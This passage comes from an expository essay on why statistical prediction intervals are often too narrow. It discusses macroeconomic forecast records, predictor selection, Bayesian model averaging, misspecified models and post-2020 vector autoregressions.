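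Lunsford and West chose 68% intervals because they had too few independent forecasts to study the tails. A typical series provides at most ten non-overlapping forecasts at the 10-year horizon, four at 25 years and two at 50 years. With ten independent forecasts, a coverage estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points if the true coverage is 68%. Even if the true coverage were 68% for every series, only about half of the series would show coverage between 58% and 78%. For stable variables, the middle half of the autoregression's results ran from 61% to 80%, so chance could account for much of the variation between series. Pooling the series reduces the sampling error less than it would if they were independent, because wars and depressions hit many countries at once.

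The interval score was not much help in choosing between models for stable variables. At ten years, the autoregression's median score was only 1% better than that of the model with independent years, although its median coverage was 70% and the other model's was 50%. The independent-years model had narrower intervals, which lowered its score almost as much as the penalties for missed outcomes raised it. The random walk's median score was about three times as high.

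Another of their models makes the same central forecasts as the model with independent years but estimates the width from slow swings in the data. For stable variables at ten years, its intervals were 39% longer at the median, and median coverage rose from 50% to 64%. Because the centres were identical, this improvement came entirely from the width. The extra width probably reflects dependence between years more than uncertainty about the mean, which with 48 or more independent years would add only about 10% to the width of an interval for a ten-year average.

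### Recent forecasts for the G7

The newest of these records comes from *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2024; updated April 2025). They forecast annual growth and inflation for 2013–2023, for the current and the next year. Their own method centers each interval on the International Monetary Fund's forecast and sets the width from the absolute errors of the Fund's forecasts in the previous 11 years. The sixth-smallest error is the half-width of the 50% interval, and the ninth-smallest is the half-width of the 80% interval.

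The ninth of 11 errors gives coverage of 9/12, or 75%, instead of the nominal 80%, by the rank argument behind conformal prediction. Observed coverage was between 64% and 76% in 2001–2012, the years Becker and her co-authors used to design the method. In 2013–2023 it was close to nominal overall, as it was for the vector autoregressions they used for comparison. All the methods covered too few outcomes after 2019, when the pandemic disrupted the data.

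They also computed two sets of intervals for one Bayesian vector autoregression, one directly from its predictive distribution and the other from its past forecast errors. The table gives the average interval scores at the 80% level, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Inflation, predictive distribution | Inflation, past errors | Growth, predictive distribution | Growth, past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
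| current year, made in autumn | 1.54 | 1.52 | 2.49 | 2.21 |
| current year, made in spring | 3.35 | 3.28 | 5.16 | 5.26 |
| next year, made in autumn | 6.76 | 6.28 | 11.04 | 11.07 |
| next year, made in spring | 8.41 | 8.04 | 12.82 | 13.27 |

The differences are mostly small, and some favor one source of width while others favor the other. They don't show that either source is better, because the outcomes cover only 11 years and seven countries whose economies often move together. Both sources reflect uncertainty about the coefficients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter uncertainty either.

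At the shortest horizon, the results depended on the source of the outcome data. For forecasts made in the autumn of the year being forecast, Becker and her co-authors found that the IMF-based intervals scored better than the vector autoregression's when they used the IMF's figures, but typically worse when they used the OECD's. Statistical agencies also revise their figures for years, and a revision can move an outcome outside an interval that had contained it. Clark used the second published estimate of GDP, because forecasters in 1985 could not have foreseen later changes in how statisticians define output.

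Forecasters can also adjust a method until it fits the test period. To guard against this, Becker and colleagues registered in advance how they will evaluate their forecasts from October 2024 onwards, and plan to report the results in 2029.

### What would settle the role of parameter uncertainty

These records show that intervals fail, but we can't use them to measure exactly how much of the failure is due to parameter uncertainty. The studies differ in their series, models, horizons and nominal levels, so we learn little from comparing a plug-in interval in one with a Bayesian interval in another. Helske and Nyblom compared both kinds of interval on the same British and Spanish growth data, but with only one ten-year forecast period per country.

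A decisive test would be to fit the same linear model to many real series, compute a plug-in interval and a full Bayesian interval from each fit, and compare their coverage and interval scores by leverage, length of record and horizon. The test would also include a second comparison using a model that lets the noise variance change, so that a poor estimate of the current noise would not hide the effect of uncertainty in the coefficients.

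In a regression with a flat prior, the Bayesian interval has the same centre as the interval that ignores parameter uncertainty, but it is wider. It therefore contains every outcome the narrower one does, plus any that fall in the two strips between their endpoints. With five coefficients and 100 observations, about nine outcomes in 1,000 would fall in these strips if the model were right. Measuring such a small share precisely takes thousands of series, which the M4 collection has. For trends fitted to ten points and extended by five years, the share would be about 17 in 100, so a few hundred series would be enough.

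The gain in coverage would still need careful interpretation, because the same extra width includes more outcomes when an interval is already too narrow for another reason. The endpoints of such an interval lie where outcomes are more common. With normal errors, widening an interval by 3% adds about 0.7 percentage points when coverage is 95% but 1.4 points when it is 80%. Comparing interval scores would show whether the extra width was worthwhile.

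## Choosing the predictors from the same data

The t interval has exact coverage only if the forecaster chose the model before seeing the data. Forecasters often try several sets of predictors, keep the one that fits best, and compute the interval as if they had never considered the others. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argued that this leaves out a source of uncertainty and often makes intervals too narrow. Chatfield, who thought errors in the model mattered more than errors in the parameters, agreed in a published comment and called the practice a "quiet scandal", a phrase he took from Leo Breiman.

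### What a search does to the noise estimate

Suppose a forecaster has 50 observations and 20 candidate predictors, which are uncorrelated with one another and unrelated to the outcome. Even a useless predictor fits some of the noise by chance. One chosen in advance would lower the sum of squared residuals by σ² on average, and dividing by n − p to get s² corrects for exactly that. But if she keeps the five candidates that fit best, they lower the sum by an average of about 2.8σ² each. Dividing by n − p still corrects for only σ² each, so s² averages about 0.80σ², and she underestimates the standard deviation of the noise by about 11%.

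The search also exaggerates the coefficients. A useless predictor gets a large coefficient only when it correlates with the noise by chance, and she keeps the predictors with large coefficients. For a typical new case, errors in the coefficients add about 0.30σ² to the variance of the forecast error, while the average leverage of 6/50 allows for only 0.12σ².

As a result, her full 95% interval contains only about 90% of new outcomes, and the plug-in interval contains about 87%. If she had fixed the five predictors in advance, the figures would have been 95% and 93%. In this example, the search lowers the full interval's coverage by about five points, and leaving out parameter uncertainty lowers coverage by another three.

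More data solve the problem only if the list of candidates stays the same. With 500 observations and the same 20 candidates, the full interval loses about half a percentage point of coverage. With 200 candidates and 50 chosen predictors, the same number of observations still gives coverage of only about 89%. Draper says more generally that parameter uncertainty adds a term of order 1/n to the forecast variance, but exaggerating how much of the outcome the model explains can distort that variance by a proportion that doesn't shrink as n grows.

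### Regressions on unrelated data

The five chosen predictors in this example would seem to explain about 28% of the variation in the outcome, and the usual F test of the regression would give a p-value of about 0.01. J. L. Adams found similar results in a much larger 1991 simulation, which Draper describes. Adams ran 114 regression strategies on artificial data in which no predictor was related to the outcome. The strategies combined up to four steps: rejecting outliers, selecting variables, transforming the predictors and transforming the outcome. The data sets had 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors.

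On such data, a valid p-value for the fit of the regression should average 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables produced an average p-value below 0.01, and the most opportunistic ones averaged well below 0.001. Draper was troubled by how closely some of the worst strategies resembled standard textbook advice.

Adams measured p-values rather than coverage, but the two are connected, because a regression that fits noise as if it were a relationship also underestimates the remaining noise. Data with no real relationships are the worst case, however. John Pratt, a statistician at Harvard, commented that selection should do less harm in the usual situation, where some predictors matter, though he still considered all-or-nothing choices inadequate.

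### Choosing a time-series model automatically

In the simulation on freerangestats.info, coverage dropped when software chose the numbers of lags and differences, even though the conditions were easy. The true process had one difference, one lag and one past shock, the software searched only within the right family of models, and the process did not change during the forecast period. The post suggests that choosing the wrong number of differences was particularly harmful at longer horizons.

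Suppose a series is really a random walk, but the search selects an autoregression in which 90% of any distance from the mean persists to the next period. If the series currently stands at its estimated mean, both models make the same central forecast. Ten steps ahead, the true standard deviation of the forecast error is 3.16σ, but the autoregression implies 2.15σ. Its 95% interval therefore contains the outcome only 82% of the time, even with σ known exactly.

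However, a search among models can't explain every shortfall in coverage. Gardner's intervals for the M-competition were also much too narrow, even though he used one kind of exponential smoothing throughout.

### The oil price forecasts of 1980

Forecasters can also report too little uncertainty even when they use many models. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. These were simulation models rather than Bayesian linear regressions, and the group did not estimate the error of any single forecast. Its final report focused on one "reference" scenario.

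Under that scenario, Draper weights the ten models equally and calculates an average forecast for 1986 of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% band of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

Draper then calculated what the band would have been with the missing uncertainty included. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08. He also had to assume the error of a single forecast, and he chose a standard deviation of 25% of the predicted price. The resulting distribution has a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Its variance has three parts:

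| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| differences between models within a scenario | 363 | 41% |
| error of a single forecast, given the model and scenario | 178 | 20% |

The original band included only the differences between models under the reference scenario. Draper's 90% interval runs from $20 to $92. He argues that anyone who had relied on it would have hedged far more, and that all the information needed to compute it was available in 1980.

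Even so, the actual price was below $14, the 1% point of his distribution. More than half of the variance from scenarios and models comes from a single scenario with a probability of 4%. In that scenario OPEC cuts production, demand hardly responds to the price, and the models forecast $121 on average. The 90% interval therefore widened mostly on the high side, with its upper end rising by $41 and its lower end falling by $7.

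### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging applies to models the same rule that the t interval applies to coefficients. The forecaster treats the right model as unknown, gives each candidate Mⱼ a posterior probability wⱼ, and mixes their predictive distributions:

p(y | data) = Σ wⱼ p(y | data, Mⱼ).

Each distribution on the right already averages over the coefficients of its own model. If model j forecasts μⱼ with variance vⱼ, and μ is the weighted average of the forecasts, the variance of the mixture is

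Σ wⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼ(μⱼ − μ)².

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their forecasts. A forecaster who selects one model sets the second sum to zero.

Suppose two models are equally likely, one predicts 10 and the other 14, and each has a normal predictive distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance within the models is 2.25 and the variance between them is 4, so the combined standard deviation is √6.25 = 2.5. If the forecaster keeps only the first model, her 95% interval runs from 7.1 to 12.9. The probability that the outcome falls in this interval is 95% under the first model but only 24% under the second, which averages to about 60%.

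The combined 95% interval runs from 7.5 to 16.5. This is slightly narrower than an interval extending 1.96 combined standard deviations either side of 12, because the mixture has two peaks and thinner tails than a normal distribution. The forecaster should therefore calculate the interval from the mixture itself, for example by simulation.

Models whose predictions are similar over the observed data can differ this much on a new case. Draper gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after a launch at 31°F in 1986. He used data from 23 earlier flights, all launched at 53°F or above, to fit six models for the probability that the cold would damage a rubber seal. Five were almost indistinguishable over the observed temperatures but gave quite different answers at 31°F. The 90% interval for the probability at that temperature was 0.5 to 1 under a single model and 0.33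 to 1 after averaging over all six.

### Where the weights come from

By Bayes' rule, wⱼ is proportional to the model's prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior for the model's coefficients. In large samples, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is roughly

log(maximum likelihood) − (k/2) log n,

where k is the number of parameters. The second term is a penalty for each extra predictor. With 50 observations, a predictor whose coefficient is 1.98 standard errors from zero just breaks even. At 2.2 standard errors, it gets a probability of about 61% if the forecaster started at 50%. Someone who selected predictors by a 5% significance test would keep it and ignore the remaining 39%.

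These weights are only approximate. Draper preferred an approximation that multiplies the odds by about 2.5 for each extra parameter, which would raise the 61% to 80%. Several statisticians who discussed his paper thought the extra factor could make the approximation worse.

The flat prior works well for the coefficients of a single model but isn't suitable for comparing models. Its integral is infinite, so it leaves an arbitrary constant in each marginal likelihood, and these constants need not cancel between models with different predictors. A very wide proper prior is also unsuitable, because as it widens, the weight moves to the model without predictors regardless of the data. Many forecasters instead use Zellner's g-prior, a normal prior centred on zero with covariance gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which carries as much information as n/g observations.

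The prior over the models matters too. With 100 candidate predictors, giving every subset the same probability puts more than 95% of the prior on models with 40 to 60 predictors. An alternative is to give each model size the same probability and divide it equally among the models of that size. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, compared eight priors over models. The prior that gives each size equal probability performed best on average, and priors that strongly favoured small models performed worst.

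### How well averaging has worked

Twenty candidate predictors give more than a million possible models, and each further candidate doubles the number. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, proposed two ways to average over models without evaluating every one. The first is a simulation that visits models in proportion to their posterior probability. The second, "Occam's window", averages over a small set of well-supported models. On data like Adams's, with no real relationships, standard selection often found a subset of predictors with a high R² and a highly significant F test, while Occam's window usually kept only the model without predictors, or a few models including that one. When several models were plausible, both averaging methods predicted better than any single model an analyst might reasonably select.

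Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, applied the method to men's body fat, with 13 predictors and 251 cases. In a published comment, Draper reported that nominal 90% intervals from a regression on all 13 predictors contained 95.0% of the cases used for fitting and 86.4% of the held-out cases. The held-out coverage was better than that of any standard selection method Hoeting and colleagues had tried, but not better than that of model averaging. It has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it is compatible with 90%. On simulated data with the same means and covariances but ten times as many cases, coverage was 89.2%.

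Draper asked why forecasters select predictors at all when the full model does so well. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley had similarly argued that we should expect extra predictors to improve a forecast, and that overfitting comes from least squares, which ignores prior knowledge about the coefficients. On this view, the forecaster should keep every predictor and use a proper prior to pull the coefficients towards zero. This advice is easiest to follow when the list of predictors is short. Draper conceded that once the list includes squares and products of the predictors, it is no longer clear what the full model is.

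Porwal and Raftery (2022) made the widest comparison in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, testing 21 methods in simulations based on 14 real data sets. The data sets had 40 to 21,263 observations and 14 to 3,116 candidate predictors. For each data set, they chose a linear model that described the data well, generated 100 artificial sets of outcomes from it, and tested forecasts on held-out cases. The three best methods all used model averaging, with a g-prior whose width depended on the sample size or the data. Using only the single most probable model instead of averaging made all three perform worse on every measure, including the interval score for 95% prediction intervals.

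Interval scores alone don't show how much averaging improved coverage. The simulations also favoured averaging, because the outcomes always came from a linear model whose predictors were among the candidates.

Seven of the 21 methods gave no intervals. Most of these, including the popular LASSO, add a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared residuals, and the forecaster usually tunes its strength on the same data. *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* warns that the tuned penalty can be quite unstable and that forecasts should reflect this instability, as those from Bayesian shrinkage models naturally do.

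### Models that nobody listed

Model averaging widens an interval only as far as the included models' forecasts differ, and the forecaster chooses which models to include. John Tukey, in his comments on Draper's paper, imagined one model with wide limits alongside either three or twelve models with narrow ones. With equal weights, the wide model gets 25% of the weight in the first case and 8% in the second, although it is equally plausible in both. Tukey would have taken the most conservative result among the models reasonable for the data. Draper replied that models with nearly the same forecasts should share the prior probability of one model, and that the forecaster should include plausible models whose forecasts differ substantially.

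David Cox doubted that the models should be given probabilities. His 1988 report on the AIDS epidemic in England and Wales had included forecasts from 11 models with a verbal discussion of their merits, and he feared that prior probabilities would add "an air of bogus quantification". Draper answered that without probabilities, officials with a limited budget would have to weigh the models by intuition. He added that choosing a noise distribution often takes just as much judgement as assigning prior probabilities to models.

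A forecaster who shares Cox's doubts can account for the search without a prior over models. She can repeat the whole search on many resampled copies of the data and record how much the forecasts vary, though Draper wrote in 1995 that little was known about how well this performs. She can also set the interval's width from the errors on held-out cases, if the search never used those cases. In the example with 20 useless candidates, those errors would have a variance of about 1.30σ², and the interval would be wide enough. But with only 50 observations, she can hardly spare any to hold out.

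Draper proposes model expansion to deal with the incomplete list. The forecaster starts from the model she would have selected and enlarges it where its assumptions are most doubtful, for example by allowing a curved relationship or noise with heavier tails. She can't include every possible model, because even for ten yes-or-no observations the set of all probability models has 1,023 dimensions, far too many for ten observations to narrow down.

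He compares this step to William Gosset's invention of the t distribution, and he expected that averaging over models would become just as routine.

A longer list of models can still give false confidence. Michael Lavine, a statistician at Duke University, pointed out that if data kept accumulating above 53°F in the *Challenger* example, nearly all the weight would go to the model that fitted best there. The variance between models would fall to zero, although nobody would have learned anything about launches at 31°F. Draper agreed that the list needs finer distinctions as the data grow.

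A model with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data show. Draper considered reserving some probability for an "other" category, but he saw no way to decide how much to reserve or what outcomes to attach to it. He concluded that the problem has no solution.

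## When the linear model is wrong or the world changes

The problem Draper describes remains even when a forecaster averages over many models, because the true process may not be among them. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes how the data arise. Its intervals can have the wrong coverage even with unlimited data. Which intervals fail, and by how much, depends on which assumption is false.

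### Unequal noise

Suppose, as in the first section's geyser example, that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, but the model assumes equal noise. With plenty of data, the posterior for σ² settles at the average variance, 2.5. The 95% intervals then extend about 3.1 units on either side of the forecast and cover the outcome in 99.8% of the low-noise cases and 88% of the high-noise ones. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help, because every setting of the parameters assumes the same noise in all cases.

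Unequal noise can also distort the intervals for the coefficients. Suppose the quiet cases lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the noisy ones at x = −3 and x = 3. The outer cases then have the most influence on the slope and are also the noisiest. With n cases, the slope estimate's true sampling variance is 0.74/n, but the model's formula gives 0.50/n, so a 95% credible interval contains the true slope only 89% of the time. If the inner cases were the noisy ones, the interval would contain it 99% of the time.

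The sandwich covariance corrects this. Instead of s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, the analyst calculates

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where eᵢ is the residual of case i. The middle term gives each case its own squared residual, so noisy cases with extreme predictors increase the variance as they should. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has this covariance and is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. He shows that in large samples this generally lowers the average loss from decisions about the parameters of the best-fitting model.

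The sandwich covariance barely changes prediction intervals for outcomes. With 100 cases, it raises the coverage of the interval at x = 3 from 88.0% to 88.1%, because nearly all of the interval's width comes from σ², which the model still sets at 2.5 when the noise variance at x = 3 is 4. To correct that interval, the forecaster needs a model in which the noise variance depends on x.

Bayesians can get a similar correction for the coefficients without replacing the posterior. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* uses a flexible model for the data and treats the straight line as a summary of that model. When the true relationship is curved and the predictors are fixed, its uncertainty estimates have better sampling properties than the usual sandwich estimator.

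### Correlated errors

Someone estimates a constant mean from 100 monthly observations and assumes independent noise. In fact, each month's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. Neighbouring observations then partly repeat the same information. The variance of the average is about

(1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3

times the σ²/100 that the posterior states, and the 95% credible interval for the mean covers it only 74% of the time.

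The prediction interval for next month still has 95% coverage overall, since the noise in a single outcome dominates its width. But using the latest error would make the interval 13% narrower, and coverage falls to 87% after an error of two standard deviations. For the average of the next 12 months, coverage is only 77%, because the monthly errors cancel less than the model assumes. This is probably why allowing for slow swings in the data improved Lunsford and West's intervals for ten-year averages.

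A version of the sandwich estimator that includes the products of neighbouring residuals corrects the interval for the mean. Adding last month's error to the model corrects the intervals for both the mean and the outcomes, if the correlation fades in this way.

### Missing predictors

A missing predictor that is unrelated to the included ones acts as extra noise. If it has a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 3, it adds 9 to the noise variance. A forecaster who estimates σ² from the residuals of a long record will include the extra variance, but one who fixes σ² in advance will not.

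Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, fitted regressions with 20 coefficients to only 30 simulated observations, with the noise variance σ² fixed at its true value of 4. They drew the true coefficients from a standard normal distribution. The prior gave each coefficient a variance of 2 and the same mean, which they varied from −10 to 10. They compared the ordinary 90% Bayesian interval with a calibrated one, whose width they adjusted until it missed at most 10% of 30 further observations. They measured coverage on 300 new cases and averaged the results over ten runs.

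With no predictor missing, the ordinary interval never quite reached 90% coverage and fell to about 50% under the most extreme priors. The shortfall near a prior mean of zero may be chance, since theory implies coverage of about 91% there. The calibrated interval reached 90% for prior means between −5 and 5 and fell short beyond that. The ordinary interval had the same width under every prior, about 10 units as implied by the design, because the posterior covariance doesn't depend on the prior mean. The calibrated interval was wider and grew as the prior moved away from the data. At a prior mean of 5, it would need to be roughly 17 units wide to cover 90% of outcomes.

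They then left out one predictor. When its coefficient was 1, the calibrated interval again reached 90% coverage, but the ordinary one did not. When the coefficient was 3, both covered less than 90%, although the calibrated interval came closer. Even with the prior centred on zero, the ordinary interval should cover about 88% of outcomes when the coefficient is 1 and 67% when it is 3.

Melev and Kauermann attribute much of the calibrated interval's shortfall to numerical limits. They widened the interval by moving further into the tails of a simulated predictive distribution, but the simulation contained too few extreme values. Conformal prediction avoids this limit by ranking the errors themselves. The rule for choosing the width was also slightly too lenient, because allowing three misses in 30 guarantees average coverage of only 27/31, or 87%.

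A missing predictor does more damage when its relationship with the included ones changes. Let y = x + z + noise, where all three terms have variance 1 and the correlation between x and z is 0.8. A regression on x alone gives a slope of 1.8, because the slope includes part of the effect of z, and its 95% intervals have the right coverage. If the correlation later disappears, coverage falls to 84% overall and to 68% at x = 2. The forecaster could not have predicted this drop from any amount of the old data.

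### Why more data makes the posterior tighter around a wrong line

When σ² is known, the posterior covariance depends on the predictors but not the outcomes, so the posterior becomes equally tight whether the outcomes follow a line or a curve.

White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate this by fitting a straight line to data from a sine curve. As the number of observations rises from 15 to 50 to 250, the credible band narrows around a line that is wrong almost everywhere. In another of their examples, the outcomes follow y = 2xᵖ + 1 plus noise with a known standard deviation of 0.4, at 40 points between x = 0 and x = 2. With p = 3, the best-fitting line is at about 5 when x = 1, while the true curve is at 3. The 95% credible interval there extends about 0.12 on either side of the line, and nominal 95% prediction intervals cover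 about a quarter of new outcomes over the whole range.

If the forecaster estimates the noise variance instead, her estimate of σ includes the misfit from the curvature and is about 1.9. Her prediction intervals cover about 96% of outcomes over the range, but almost none near x = 2, where the curve rises far above the line.

When a model is misspecified, the posterior still concentrates, under suitable conditions, on the parameter setting that gives the data the highest average log density, even if that setting describes the data badly. This happens because each new observation multiplies the posterior odds between two settings by the ratio of the probability densities they give it. If one setting's average log density is 0.05 lower than another's, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of about 150 after 100 observations and by a factor of more than 10²¹ after 1,000. For a linear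 model with normal noise, the posterior concentrates on the line with the smallest average squared error and on a σ² equal to that error.

### Giving the data less weight

Even this modest result can fail at realistic sample sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen describe a simple case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017). For each observation they toss a coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise with mean zero. On tails, x and y are exactly zero. The best forecast is zero everywhere, and the candidate models include it.

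They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 to 100 such observations, averaging over the degrees. The averaged curve overfitted badly, although about half of the points lay exactly on the true curve. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards increasingly complex models. When they removed the points at zero, which made the noise level the same for every point again, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked very well.

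The cause is the predictive variance, σ² + xᵀSx. The second term is small at x = 0, where the polynomials nearly agree, and large elsewhere, where they disagree. A mixture of many complicated curves with a small σ² can therefore imitate unequal noise, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture gives the outcomes a high probability density, but its central forecasts are poor.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

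posterior ∝ likelihoodᵑ × prior.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η as follows:

1. List candidate values of η, from 1 downwards.
2. For each value, go through the data in order, and compute the posterior from the observations before each outcome.
3. Calculate the negative log density of that outcome under each parameter setting, and average these losses over the posterior.
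4. Add up the averages, and choose the η with the smallest total.

Step 3 scores each setting separately instead of scoring their averaged forecast, so a mixture can't score well by producing a forecast that none of its members could produce alone. In the polynomial example, the algorithm chose an η of about 0.4. Across the experiments with wrong models, it gave much smaller squared errors than ordinary Bayes and a better estimate of how large those errors would be. When the model was right, it was hardly worse.

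With known σ² and a flat prior, an η of 0.4 multiplies the posterior variance of every coefficient by 2.5. This widens the credible intervals but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. A single η also can't raise one coefficient's variance and lower another's, as the sandwich can. SafeBayes improves the centre and average width of intervals for outcomes, but it doesn't make the width vary with the noise. Even the best setting in the coin example has a single σ², half the variance of the noisy cases, so its 95% interval covers all the points at zero but only 83% of the others.

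Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes for someone who cares only about the log density of the outcomes. They also say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same trouble.

### Judging the averaged forecast

White and her co-authors take almost the opposite approach to SafeBayes. They choose a distribution for the coefficients by scoring the averaged forecast on the data, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. If no single line fits, averaging over different lines can give the data a higher density than the best line alone, so the distribution stays wide. In their polynomial example, it widened as the curve became more bent, while the ordinary posterior hardly changed. This method addresses the intervals for outcomes, but the spread of the coefficients no longer describes uncertainty about the best line, so it can't be used for credible intervals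 for that line's slope.

Other statisticians drop the prior and the likelihood and start from a rule for simulating future observations. In predictive Bayesian inference, the analyst simulates a long future from the rule, adds it to the data, computes the quantity of interest from the whole, and repeats. The spread of the results serves as the posterior. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that its coverage depends on the simulation rule. For a population mean, if the rule gets the mean right, the large-sample coverage of a 95% set is

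P(|Z| ≤ 1.96 √(V/V₀)),

where V is the variance of the simulated observations in the long run and V₀ the true variance.

In tests with 100, 200 and 500 observations, a rule with the right variance gave coverage of 92% to 96%, and one with too little variance gave 71% to 75%. The gap did not close as the number of observations grew.

They also estimated the 95% point of a skewed population with a rule that assumed normal data. The sets' coverage of the true point fell from 51% with 100 observations to 10% with 500, because the sets shrank around a point about 0.2 too low. This error affects forecasts much less. If a forecaster used the low point as a one-sided 95% limit for the next outcome, it would still cover about 93% of outcomes.

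Frazier and Wang propose checking the rule with simulated data sets, much as Rubin checked Bayesian models. The result depends on which features of the simulated and observed data the analyst compares. With the skewed data, a check of the variance never rejected the normal rule, while a check of the skewness rejected it at least 99% of the time. In a regression for 2,139 patients with HIV, a normal rule reproduced the overall spread of the outcomes but not the largest residuals. A rule based on the t distribution reproduced both.

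### Coefficients that drift

All of these repairs assume that the future resembles the past. A dynamic linear model lets the coefficients change instead:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where wₜ is a random change with covariance W. Before each new outcome, the forecaster adds W to the posterior covariance, and after seeing the outcome she updates by Bayes' rule as usual. The covariance therefore stops shrinking when the information from each new outcome just balances the uncertainty added by the drift.

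If a series has noise variance 1 around a level that drifts with variance 0.1 per period, the posterior variance of the level settles at 0.27, and the 95% interval for the next outcome extends 2.29 units either side of the forecast. Each update moves the estimated level 27% of the way to the latest outcome, which is exponential smoothing with a = 0.27. For the outcome ten periods ahead, the interval extends 2.95 units either side. A forecaster who assumed a constant level and averaged 100 past observations would get one-step intervals about a third wider, but they would cover only a little under 90% of outcomes. Her model treats the drift as noise, so her interval is wider than the actual noise warrants and is centred in the wrong place.

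This model works for gradual change. If the level suddenly jumps by 5 units, the next four intervals cover about 1%, 12%, 38% and 62% of outcomes. A larger drift variance W would speed up the recovery but widen every interval in calm periods. W must also be estimated, and a short record contains little information about it.

The noise variance can also change. Clark's constant-variance intervals for the US economy were too wide for this reason, and letting the coefficients drift would not have fixed them.

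### Vector autoregressions after March 2020

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. In a vector autoregression with constant noise variance, a few such months can change the estimated coefficients substantially, because least squares weights large errors heavily.

The simplest response was to leave out March to June 2020, as the economists Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song recommended. They found that forecasts made after the extreme period were then about as good as those made before the pandemic. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) accepted in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* that this may be good enough for estimating the coefficients, but objected to it for forecasting because it ignores evidence that the noise has grown.

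They multiply the noise in all the variables by a common factor sₜ. This factor equals 1 before March 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then decays towards 1 at a rate estimated from the data. Estimation weights each month's data by 1/sₜ², so a month with sₜ = 10 gets a hundredth of the weight of a normal month. In forecasting, the future noise has standard deviation sₜσ, so the intervals stay wide until the factor has decayed.

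The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factor is 5 in the latest month and 80% of its excess over 1 persists from each month to the next. Next month's factor is then 4.2. If the coefficients are known, a 95% interval from a model that left out the pandemic would cover only 36% of outcomes next month, and 88% of the noise a year later. The actual loss of coverage depends on how quickly volatility returned to normal, which nobody could know in the summer of 2020. In the working paper version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri warned that discarding the data vastly underestimates uncertainty. In the journal version (2022), they say only that it may underestimate it.

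In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia gives each pandemic month its own dummy variable, with a prior that controls how much of that month's movement the dummy absorbs. At one extreme of the prior, this is equivalent to leaving those months out. In his application, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from those months.

Economists used these methods to repair the models after seeing the shock. The models used to produce intervals in February 2020 had no factor for a pandemic, and averaging over their coefficients could not add one.

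### A richer model or a record of errors

A Bayesian can handle each of these failures by enlarging the model to allow noise that depends on x, correlated errors, or coefficients that drift. The alternative is to keep the simple model for the central forecast and set the interval's width from its past forecast errors.

In the example with noise of 1 and 2, a richer model gives better intervals than a single width based on the pooled errors. The pooled width is ±3.30 for every case, which covers 99.9% of the quiet cases and 90% of the noisy ones. A model with the right noise in each half gives ±1.96 and ±3.92, with 95% coverage in both. Its average interval score is 7.0, against 8.3 for the pooled width. The richer model can also provide intervals for totals and for long horizons, for which few past errors exist.

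But the forecaster has to think of the right extension, and each one adds parameters. If she allows for unequal noise when the real problem is that the relationship is curved, the new interval may be no better than the old one. If she sets the width from past errors instead, she doesn't need to identify the cause. But this doesn't protect her from a future change, and after one happens, the width adjusts only as new errors arrive.

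Forecasters can also use a model to vary the interval's width over time and past errors to correct its overall size, as Gibbs and Candès did for stock volatility. Their results are good evidence for doing both, but they come from long daily records. Ten annual observations are too few to rank errors or estimate a changing variance reliably.

To choose between the answers, forecasters would need to apply both to the same series, computing intervals from the simple model, from a richer one, and from the past errors of each. They would choose the extensions in advance, then compare interval scores and coverage in calm periods, in turbulent periods, and immediately after a miss. Becker and her co-authors have done a small part of this for the G7.

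Breaks are the hardest part to test because few occur and each affects many series at once. Forecasts of 100 economic series for April 2020 are closer to one independent test of how the methods perform under a sudden shock than to 100.
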